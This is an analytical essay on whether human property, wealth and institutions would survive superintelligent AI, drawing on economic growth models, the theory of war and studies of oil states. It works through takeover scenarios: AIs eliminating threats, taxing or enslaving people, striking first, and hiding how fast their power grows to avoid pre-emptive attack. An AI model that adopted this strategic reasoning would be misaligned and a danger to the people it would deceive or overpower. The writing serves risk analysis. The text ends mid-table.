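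Patience can also lead to war. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, study opponents who can agree to a truce but not to disarm, and whose future strength depends on who wins a fight today. Suppose two equal rivals share an income of 100 a year and each spends 20 on weapons, which leaves each with 30. A war would cost them this year's income, but the winner would get the full 100 every year afterwards and need no weapons. Each side can then expect an average of 50 a year from next year on, so war is better than the truce if the discount factor is above 0.6. In their laboratory experiment, people choosing between a certain payment from a settlement and the uncertain result of a conflict chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue.

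Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found in a model that conflict wastes more when the sides value the future more and when resources could grow faster. Patient AIs in a rapidly growing economy would meet both conditions. This effect matters most while people or rival AIs can still threaten a superintelligence, because it then has something to gain by eliminating them. An AI that nobody can threaten lacks this reason to attack, though it may still want the land others occupy.

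Some safety researchers have proposed making AIs short-sighted so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would take everything at once. That is true of an AI that already has enough power, but short-sightedness might keep it from gaining that power. Suppose a takeover requires an investment of 10 a year for five years and then pays 100. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of the investment is about 45 and that of the payoff is 77. With a discount factor of 0.5, these fall to 19 and 3, so the AI never starts. Short-sightedness is therefore dangerous mainly if the AI can gain power with little investment or people hand it over.

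Current language models give some evidence about how patient an AI might be, though none of it comes from an AI pursuing its own long-term goals. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. This patience varied with the context. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, the model picked the ten-year payment about half the time, although the money would arrive too late. Only leading commercial models almost always chose correctly. By adjusting the small model's internal activity, the researchers more than tripled its odds of preferring long-term options, which suggests that developers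 may be able to control how patient an AI is.

In *EconEvals* (2025), which tests how language models make economic decisions, models chose for a user between 100 dollars now and more money later. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model may only be predicting what a person would want. When a researcher asked a chatbot about such a choice in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how impatient people typically are. A chatbot may be wrong about its own reasoning, but if this account is right, these choices are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would weigh its own future.

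### What people would be left with

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But the land example shows that it can also happen with a patient AI. Even when Thompson's conditions for avoiding catastrophe hold, people's lives can still be very bad.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
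| Courts can punish it | Fear of penalties | The market price of what they sell |
| People can move to rivals | Loss of the people who leave | Enough to stop them from leaving |
| One AI taxes everyone | Loss of future taxes | Enough to keep them productive |
| One AI enslaves everyone | Loss of future work | Whatever food, healthcare and education pay for themselves |
| People demand payment first | Too little to steal | Gains from trade, or subsistence if the AI will not wait |

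In the village example, taxation left people with a quarter of their untaxed output, because they worked less as taxes rose. If they had to keep working as long as they could eat, the AI could take everything above subsistence. Payment in advance might not leave them much better off, because a trader without competitors, Leeson notes, could pay barely more than villagers would get from producing only for themselves.

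Thompson suggests the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax schedule, because people who feel secure produce more. Olson doubts that anyone can fully trust such promises, since no judge can overrule an autocrat. He knows of no long line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property. He partly blames succession crises, which an AI that never died would avoid, but people would still have no way to make it keep its promises.

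Thompson also applies the argument to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would keep them healthy and educate them if this increased their output, and would avoid "gratuitous cruelty". This doesn't rule out cruelty that makes people work harder. In the exchange with Hanson on Econlib, Caplan pointed out that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on forced labourers, who could not quit without being killed. Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong. His reply is a reason to doubt that slavery would be common, but it doesn't address how slave owners would treat the people they owned.

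Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, which would include an AI taxing or enslaving humanity forever. Thompson's argument therefore applies mainly to the risk of extinction. Even on extinction, the argument is limited because it treats humanity as a single producer. An AI could keep the people who produced more than their share of the land was worth to it and remove everyone else.

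### A paperclip maker that stays weak

Thompson assumes that the superintelligence can control any other AIs it creates. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that it might not be able to, and that this could stop it from becoming dangerous.

Gans starts with a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI enters it with no strength. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI should keep growing stronger until it owns everything. But Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip maker would need to switch on an AI whose goal was to gain power. That AI would soon be stronger than its creator and would take the paperclip maker's resources along with everyone else's.

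The paperclip maker therefore leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It is willing to create research AIs, because they don't gain power and it can withhold resources from them. Since the paperclip maker remains too weak to steal, it has to buy its materials, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

The paperclip maker might try to design a helper that seized resources, handed them over and then shut itself down. Gans doubts that this would work, because the helper could never be certain that it had finished its job. It would therefore have a reason to keep running and gathering power, using resources that the paperclip maker wanted.

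Gans acknowledges that the result fails if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. It would also fail if the AI could make stronger copies that shared its goals, because it would have no conflict of interest with them. The argument also depends on the helper being certain to turn on its creator. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 100 paperclips by itself, 10,000 with a loyal helper and none if the helper betrays it. To make as many paperclips as possible on average, it should build the helper whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. AI companies already take this kind of gamble when they build systems they are not sure they can control.

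## The case that institutions would not survive the transition

The protection Assadi describes lasts only while AIs want to keep the property system, and the protection Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while courts can enforce contracts. Both need a legal order that still works when machines are strong enough to ignore it. Critics think this order might fail before then, and some blame economists for leaving that possibility out of their models. The theory of war adds a more specific worry by explaining how two sides can destroy an arrangement both would rather keep.

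### What economic models hold fixed

Kulveit describes economic modelling as squeezing a very complicated world into about ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so the results depend mostly on the starting assumptions. One such assumption is that property is secure, but communist, colonial and despotic governments have shown how much that depends on power. A model in which the retired teacher keeps receiving dividends therefore assumes that those in power will continue to respect property rights.

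Kulveit thinks AI could upset even more basic concepts. Market models need a definite number of buyers and sellers, but an AI can copy itself, split or merge. If 10,000 copies of one AI each run a shop and never undercut one another, a market that looks competitive is really a monopoly. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because giving orders inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than buying the same work on the market. AI could make both much cheaper, with unpredictable effects on the size of firms. Models also usually treat humans as the only consumers. If AIs own capital and spend it on their own goals, the economy can grow without producing anything people want.

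People's wishes might not be stable either. Parents can change most of a five-year-old's preferences, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new. The law therefore limits how adults may use this influence. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from much more capable AIs. Without it, an AI adviser might persuade the teacher to sign away her shares, and a court could uphold the transfer. One reader replied that modern societies already restrict addictive products and are still fairly free in other ways, so such protection need not replace markets altogether.

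Kulveit shows how quickly doubts add up by imagining an analysis that needs ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, all ten hold in 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of cases. If the first had a 60 per cent chance and each of the others a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones held, all ten would hold in 23 per cent of cases. If some assumptions made others less likely, as Kulveit believes they do in the worst analyses, the figure could be below 0.6 per cent. A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. The teacher might live comfortably because a generous government supported her, even if her shares had become worthless.

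Mowshowitz makes a similar list of the assumptions behind *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Besides the human owners and secure property mentioned earlier, the essay assumes a world that continues to support human life and, for its tax proposals, a working human government that can collect the money. Mowshowitz points out that a heavy tax on wealth is itself a mild way of not respecting property. The tax proposals therefore require a state strong enough to take a large part of the biggest fortunes and to stop everyone else from doing so.

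The post that includes Yudkowsky's crayon index card also includes a comment from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that property ownership certainly hasn't been robust to changes of this size in the past. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about the same debate, raises the possibility that AI will change everything so thoroughly that normal property relations lose all meaning. These remarks are more assertions than arguments, but Mowshowitz gives a reason: AIs will find it hard to do business if they can't own property, and will end up with nearly all the capital if they can. If people then lose their wealth too slowly, Mowshowitz expects AIs to join in taking it while respecting one another's property, as stronger groups have often done to weaker ones. Assadi's case depends on AIs finding it too dangerous to treat people's property differently from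 their own.

### Owners who are no longer needed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world of many competing AIs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the conditions he assumes in his economic forecast, including little regulation and strong protection of property. Under these conditions, he expects much the same outcome as Hanson, with very low wages and very rich owners of capital.

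Bostrom compares workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them and owners sold many to meatpackers. Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically, but both advantages depend on institutions. Without courts or a government that answered to them, people whose work had lost its value would be in much the same position as the horses.

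Bostrom doubts that human owners would keep up with machines even if their property were secure. An investor who is both rich and skilled can earn more than one who is only rich, and machines would have more skill. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all capital and earn 20 per cent a year, while machines earn 30 per cent and everyone reinvests everything. Machines would own half of all capital after about 27 years. A person could earn as much as the machines by having an AI manage their money, but only if that AI did what its owner wanted.

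In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) asks who should own machines that invent their own successors. One option is to trace each new machine back to the last humans who invented one and pay their heirs forever. But societies protect inventors' profits largely because profits encourage invention. Once machines do the inventing, Francois argues, governments could share the income among everyone without slowing growth. Private property would then lose its usual economic defence at the time when owners came to depend on it for all their income.

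Mowshowitz disputes a similar claim by Trammell and Patel, arguing that whoever directed the machines would still change their plans in response to taxes. Francois expects owners to resist anyway, and predicts "human unrest on a massive scale" if they succeed in keeping everything. Countries that lead in AI because they tax success lightly may be the least willing to change. Their elites might also keep power for a long time, since Soviet leaders ruled for decades after losing their people's cooperation, even without intelligent robots. Francois assumes that fail-safes would stop rogue machines, so in this account institutions could fail even if every AI did as its owner wished.

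### Fast growth and unrest

Growth might cause unrest even if it made the average person richer. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (Olson, 1963) disputed the common view that economic growth brings political stability. A 2006 retrospective on the article in The American Interest, also titled *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, explains that rapid growth gives economic power to new people while the old elite keeps its prestige and political power. Growth also weakens the families, classes and guilds that people used to be loyal to. Those who have risen and those who have fallen both have reasons to challenge the existing order.

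Olson also argued that most people could become poorer while the economy grew. Suppose four households earn 10 each and a fifth household earns 60. After a boom, the four earn 9 each and the fifth earns 104. Average income has risen by 40 per cent, but the typical household has lost a tenth of its income. Inflation can have the same effect if prices rise faster than wages.

The evidence for Olson's thesis is mixed. A retrospective in The American Interest judges it at least half right but calls a few of his points silly, including his use of the growing Communist vote in 1950s Czechoslovakia, where the government controlled the elections. Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable, which the retrospective attributes to clear rules that the Allies imposed. Olson wrote in a footnote that his thesis would fit countries like the United States least, because their institutions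 had developed amid constant change. But those institutions have never had to adjust to growth of 45 per cent a year.

One reader of *Dos Capital* linked this kind of unrest to property, arguing that people with no stake in the existing order stop upholding it, so extreme inequality can destroy the property rights it depends on. If so, a model in which inequality grows without limit can't also assume that property stays secure. But unrest is expensive for the rich too, and very rich owners could afford to buy peace, so critics need to explain why they wouldn't.

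### Why both sides might fight at a loss

Political scientists have asked the same question about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys things, so some peaceful division should be better for both sides. Salib and Goldstein's war example rests on the same point, and Barnett cited Fearon for it, but most of Fearon's article is about why rational opponents fail to settle.

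Hidden information is one reason institutions might not survive the transition. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. An AI that had found a way to disable the power grid would face the same difficulty, because demonstrating the method would let engineers repair the weakness.

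Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that hidden information doesn't adequately explain why wars start or why they last. Opponents learn a lot about each other by fighting, yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Sometimes learning the truth leads to war, as when Britain became convinced in 1939 that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler.

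Powell puts more weight on Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one couldn't be held to it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The prospect of a long future together doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's many small trades would help only if they made a living trading partner worth more than a successful ambush.

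### An example of shifting power

Suppose people share the economy's output with an AI they don't control. Output is 100 a year, so with a discount factor of 0.9, all output from now on is worth 1,000 today. People would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 10 per cent chance from next year on. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 100.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole 100 this year. After that 900 remains, and a 10 per cent chance of winning it is worth 90. The AI would also pay up to 100, its own cost of fighting, to avoid a fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 90 + 100 = 290 to people, so they attack.

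| | People get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| A fight this year | 500 | 300 |
| A deal that both would prefer | 600 | 400 |
| The best terms for people that the AI would keep | 290 | 710 |

*Illustrative values in today's terms. The fight destroys 200.*

The AI would be willing to promise people 600, since it would keep 400 instead of the 300 it can expect from a fight this year. But at least 500 of the 600 would come due after the AI had become almost certain to win. It could then get 710 by fighting, so people have no reason to believe the promise.

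Powell derives a general condition for such breakdowns:

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

Here B is the total value at stake, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could get by fighting now, M₁′ is what the rising side could get by fighting in the next period, and δ is the discount factor. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures their combined saving from keeping the peace. In the example, the shift is 710 − 300 = 410 and the saving is 1,000 − 800 = 200. The AI's best believable offer falls short of what people want by the difference, 210.

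Fast growth makes the problem worse because it puts more of the value in the future, when the AI will be stronger. If only 20 of the 1,000 came this year, peace would be worth at most 20 + 98 + 100 = 218 to people.

As Fearon points out, the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Neither side has misjudged the other or wants to do harm for its own sake. If people were the declining side, they might seize data centres or cancel AIs' property rights, so humans could well be the first to break the legal order.

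The AI can work this out too, and if it expects an attack this year, it gains nothing by waiting for better odds. Suppose striking first would raise its chance of winning this year from 40 to 60 per cent. It would then get 500 by attacking and 300 by letting people attack first. It could also hide how fast it was improving, so that people didn't realise they were about to lose their advantage. Fearon shows that no peace can sustain itself if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. He doubts that this alone has caused many wars, but thinks it makes other causes more dangerous.

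These models predict that a rising AI would keep the peace while it grew if people didn't attack it. That prediction may be too reassuring. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

The same reasoning applies to governments that fully control their AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A country about to gain an overwhelming advantage could promise to treat its rivals generously, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards.

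### Order without a sheriff

Order could survive the loss of a central authority. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as any situation where no higher authority controls who takes or holds resources, and finds that it can be stable. Each participant divides effort between producing and fighting. The resulting balance lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive.

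The first condition depends on how decisive fighting is. Suppose one side puts twice as much effort into fighting as the other, and the ratio of their shares is 2^m, where m measures decisiveness. If m is 0.5, the side making more effort gets 59 per cent of what they are fighting over. If m is 3, it gets 89 per cent and can use the extra income to widen its lead.

Advanced AI could undermine both conditions for stable anarchy, which are that a small advantage in conflict isn't decisive and that everyone has enough to survive. If a single software flaw opened every computer of a certain type, a slightly better attacker might capture all of them. People also need food and machines don't, so if machines took over farmland, people would be the first to run short of what they need to survive. According to Hirshleifer, anarchy that breaks down may give way to a formless scramble or to a more organised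 system such as a hierarchy. A hierarchy would bring back property rules, but whoever was at the top would decide whether people could own anything.

### How a deal might hold

Defenders of the growth models can answer that nobody has to study every scenario at once. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that mocks the idea of shareholders becoming galactic landlords, agreed that property might not survive but defended considering its survival as one of many possible scenarios. On this reading, Trammell and Patel ask only what would follow if property did survive. Their tax proposals could still be worth preparing, just as a pension is worth having even though its owner may die young.

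Kulveit objects to narrow results that spread through summaries and social media as if they were forecasts, but not to narrow models whose limits are clear. For forecasts and policy advice, Kulveit wants economists to follow the argument even into government and military technology. This distinction seems fair, but it means that the growth models offer no evidence that property would survive.

The war models also simplify heavily by treating each side as a single decision-maker. People in the example would gain 210 by attacking together, but AI companies and their customers might lose, and each country might prefer to leave the fighting to others. Humanity could fail to attack because it couldn't agree to. That would keep the peace for a while, but the AI would keep growing stronger without having conceded anything.

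An outside enforcer could solve the problem, as a sheriff would for the gunslingers. It would have to stay stronger than the AI over time, so today's courts might not qualify. Other AIs could be the enforcers if they remained strong and independent enough. People would also have less reason to attack if they could verify that the AI would keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. But that would be a success for alignment research and would not show that incentives alone were enough.

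The AI could also limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or restricting the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In the example, a peaceful deal becomes possible if people would still have at least a one-in-three chance of winning next year, since 100 + 900/3 + 100 = 500. The AI might hand over some of its chips or let people control its power supply. Inspectors would have to be able to determine whether it had hidden copies of itself elsewhere.

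Making war more destructive also helps to prevent it. Powell's model implies that very patient sides will fight if their chances of winning suddenly shift by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of everything that fighting would destroy. That limit is 25 percentage points for a war that would destroy 20 per cent of everything, and about 2 points for one that would destroy 2 per cent. Salib and Goldstein's proposed system for crippling chip production after a takeover would raise the limit, while weapons that win quickly and with little destruction would lower it.

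The most direct remedy the theory suggests is gradual change. Suppose people's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year instead of by 50 at once. A fight next year would still be worth 0.55 × 1,000 − 100 = 450 to them, or 405 in today's terms. The AI has to hand over only 95 this year to match the 500 they could get by fighting now, and it can pay that out of the year's output of 100. The next year it pays 90, then 85, and so on. After ten years people have a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a fight would cost them as much as they could expect to gain. The AI then has no reason to keep paying, even though nobody has attacked anyone. People would keep what they had saved from the earlier payments only as long as the AI left it alone.

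## The case that stable institutions could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they couldn't run without people, and that AI could end this dependence while leaving the institutions in place. Even in a peaceful transition, with courts open, elections held on time and the retired teacher's dividends arriving every quarter, her town could lose its school because no employer would need the pupils when they grew up. It could later lose its hospital because the government would gain nothing from keeping workers healthy. If the paper is right, preventing a violent breakdown would not be enough to keep people safe.

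### What institutions have needed people for

People can influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have had even more influence simply by being needed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Cafés try to sell coffee their customers like because those customers have money to spend, and most of them have it because some other business needs their work.

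Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, as well as a public that mostly obeys the law without constant force. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on their neighbours. States built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations.

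This dependence also limited how long an institution could go on harming people. A state that starved its workers and soldiers grew weaker and eventually collapsed, but a state that used machines as workers and soldiers might be able to starve its people without growing weaker or collapsing.

### Why each replacement makes sense

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that in 2030 does a junior employee's work 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better for 10,000 dollars a year. A company that likes its staff might keep them for a while, but cheaper rivals would take its customers. Drago and Laine expect most firms to stop hiring juniors, then lay off one level of staff after another. In a few firms, the board might eventually replace the chief executive with AI. Regulation, unions and customers who value prestige or personal contact could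 slow this.

Governments face similar pressure from rival states, and individuals may find an AI companion more patient than their friends. Institutions could stop serving people without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

It may also be hard to notice when people lose their leverage. Suppose a general strike can force a government to back down as long as people do at least 30 per cent of essential work. Automating the first tenth of that work saves money and leaves a strike as effective as before, and so does automating the next tenth. Reducing people's share from 35 to 25 per cent saves just as much money, but it also lets the government ignore a strike.

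### How losses in one area cause losses in others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state might correct the economy, or public opinion might correct the state, can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from automation can lobby for rules that favour more automation, then spend the extra profit on more lobbying.

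Redistribution can also make people more vulnerable. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen 40,000 dollars a year, it makes up for lost wages. But citizens then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It could threaten to cut payments in any district that voted against it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people rely on the state for their safety just as it has less reason to care about them.

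Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human followers. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from the text. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

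In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying things that only people need. If the teacher's dividends rose fivefold while the price of food rose twentyfold, she could buy only a quarter as much food as before, even though her fund never missed a payment. People could die out this way even if no AI wanted to kill them.

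### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine describe a similar loss of incentives but focus more on the people in charge. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or can threaten leaders' hold on power. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens, since better schools don't produce more oil. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that rely on AI revenue lose their reason to invest in people.

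Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British revenue. By comparison, *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If wages disappeared, the United States would have to replace a larger share of its revenue than Norway gets from oil.

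Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

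Resource income can't explain the difference, since it was about the same per person. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in most Gulf monarchies, and especially Oman, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would help people much in an automated economy. Rulers who buy off the public can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

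Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. Its government also still gets most of its revenue from other sources, so it never stopped needing working taxpayers.

### What studies of oil and democracy find

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. Ross also finds that bad government discourages exploration, so the effect of government on oil production should make the link look weaker than it is.

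Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, statistically combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy, though the size of the association varied considerably between regions and institutions. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tracked three measures of democracy and freedom over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of them.

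The evidence is weaker for countries that are already democratic. Ross describes some studies that found oil made democracies more stable, others that found no such benefit, and a few that found it helped wealthy democracies with strong institutions but harmed weaker ones.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested how oil discoveries affected democracy in 12 countries. They compared each country with a weighted mixture of countries that had not had an oil shock, choosing the weights so that the mixture closely matched the real country before its shock. Afterwards, the oil countries scored on average 8 per cent lower on democracy than their mixtures. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would lower a score of 0.60 to about 0.55, or by about one point on the original 21-point scale. Countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and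 Colombia, showed no significant change.

This study's main test covers the years after oil discoveries peaked, when Masi and Ricciuti expect rulers to hold on more tightly to what remains. AI doesn't run out, so the study is a poor guide to it. Drago and Laine nevertheless cite the study as showing what happens after a country discovers oil.

Who controls the money also seems to matter. Lall's reanalysis of earlier data supports the view that oil harmed democracy only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and could seize the profits. Private companies own most advanced AI today. If AI follows the same pattern, the danger to democracy may depend on whether governments take control of AI income, as many plans for sharing it require.

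The oil evidence supports a moderate version of the argument. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes can more easily remain undemocratic, but established democracies often survive oil wealth. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. That is plausible, but every country so far has needed them, so there is no data on how much stronger the effect would be.

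### Why owning today's capital may not help

The history of European landowners suggests that people who own shares would not be safe if governments neglected everyone else. Before the Industrial Revolution, these landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had little economic or political influence, even though in many countries nobody had seized their estates.

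The most valuable kind of capital had changed from land to factories, railways and mines. Landowners could have invested in these, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or buy into. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never had to sell a large share. A fund that owns every listed company would similarly miss out if most new wealth came from unlisted companies.

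Landowners also failed to capture the gains through rent. Suppose a field yields 100 a year and the tenant family needs 60 to live. Everyone knows roughly what a field yields, so the landlord can charge nearly 40. If someone builds a factory on the field and earns 1,000, the landlord might charge 80 and consider it a good bargain, because he doesn't know what the factory earns and its owner can rent elsewhere. Human investors could have the same trouble judging what an AI-run business was worth.

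If newcomers take half of the wealth created each time the economy doubles, the old owners' share falls by a quarter with each doubling. After ten doublings they hold about 6 per cent of all wealth, although they are 58 times richer than they were. Unlike in the earlier example based on Hanson's growth rates, the human share would shrink even if people saved as much as the machines did.

However, the newcomers who overtook the landowners were other people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the humans who own the capital, and they could have AIs manage their money. The post predicts that wealth will end up with a small group of people instead of with AIs. Even then, the retired teacher would fall behind if her fund couldn't buy into the right companies.

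*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of one of Drago and Laine's essays, predicts that AI will further entrench existing powers. The landowners' decline suggests that established wealth could instead lose its position to newcomers. Neither outcome would protect a small shareholder, who owns capital without controlling it.

### Elites who no longer need the public

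*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how such a small group could form, in a scenario it presents as unlikely but catastrophic. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies their own lenient rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, they become partners of the state. They could then punish a country by cutting off its AI, which would have an effect much like a national strike.

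Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states largely to prevent socialist revolutions after industrialisation. An elite with robots for workers and soldiers would have nothing to fear from the public and no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho imagines the rich withdrawing into isolated palaces and seeing no reason for the masses to exist once machines could provide the same services as people with less energy.

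This scenario doesn't depend on rapid growth. Carvalho expects that people who have to compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. If human productivity collapsed, total output could fall sharply, and the vast wealth that is supposed to make sharing cheap might never be created.

Competition policy is one of Carvalho's main remedies. It could prevent a few companies from controlling the economy, but it would do less to make elites need the public. Fifty competing AI companies might charge lower prices than two would, but they still wouldn't need human workers.

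Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that even the elite could lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, that their AIs, if truthful, would warn them of what was coming, and that so few parties should be able to agree to stop.

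Formal power can become ceremonial. The British government still acts in the king's name, though the king decides very little. An AI that served a ministry faithfully might similarly treat the minister as someone who only signs papers. The comparison is imperfect because British kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's supporters executed one king and other opponents overthrew another, and later kings gave way more readily. Without a similar threat, it is less clear why a president would let an AI take over in practice.

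### Acting while people still have leverage

People could change the rules before they lose the power to do so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. These accounts describe a society moving towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, whereas people facing new technology have usually argued, organised and resisted.

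Workers have already won some limits on automation by striking. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI use in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, and how American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. But these strikes worked because employers still needed the strikers. Jedlička also warns that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval, so resistance might not produce an orderly correction.

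*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about timing, arguing that a slow decline would give people years to understand the problem, with powerful AI to help them. If AIs did earn substantial wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. This reply is weaker if growing wealth hides people's loss of influence until strikes and elections no longer change much.

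Sharing would be cheap in a large enough economy. Suppose output is $80,000 per person and the government wants to pay everyone $40,000. That takes half of all output today, but only 2.5 per cent if output grows twentyfold. Even if output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, that growth would take about six and a half years. If wages collapsed early in that period, governments would need high taxes just as they lost revenue from taxes on employment. Dorrell cites research at the International Monetary Fund which found that a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain would cost households more than twice as much income as it raised.

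*Position* therefore recommends passing a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Norway's experience supports the general idea of building good institutions before the money arrives. But a later parliament could repeal the tax, and the people it protected might by then have little bargaining power. The tax would last longer if a constitution protected it or enough powerful people also benefited from it.

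### Which remedies would keep working

A token tax may also be the wrong tax to protect. *Capital in the 22nd Century* proposes taxing capital, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares this with many alternatives. In the second paper's model, AI software can spread almost instantly to any suitable hardware, so once machines can do all essential work, chips and robots are the scarce inputs. Their owners eventually receive nearly all income, while AI software's share falls towards zero. A token tax would help at first, but its revenue would shrink as a share of the economy.

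| Policy | What people receive | Main weakness under full automation |
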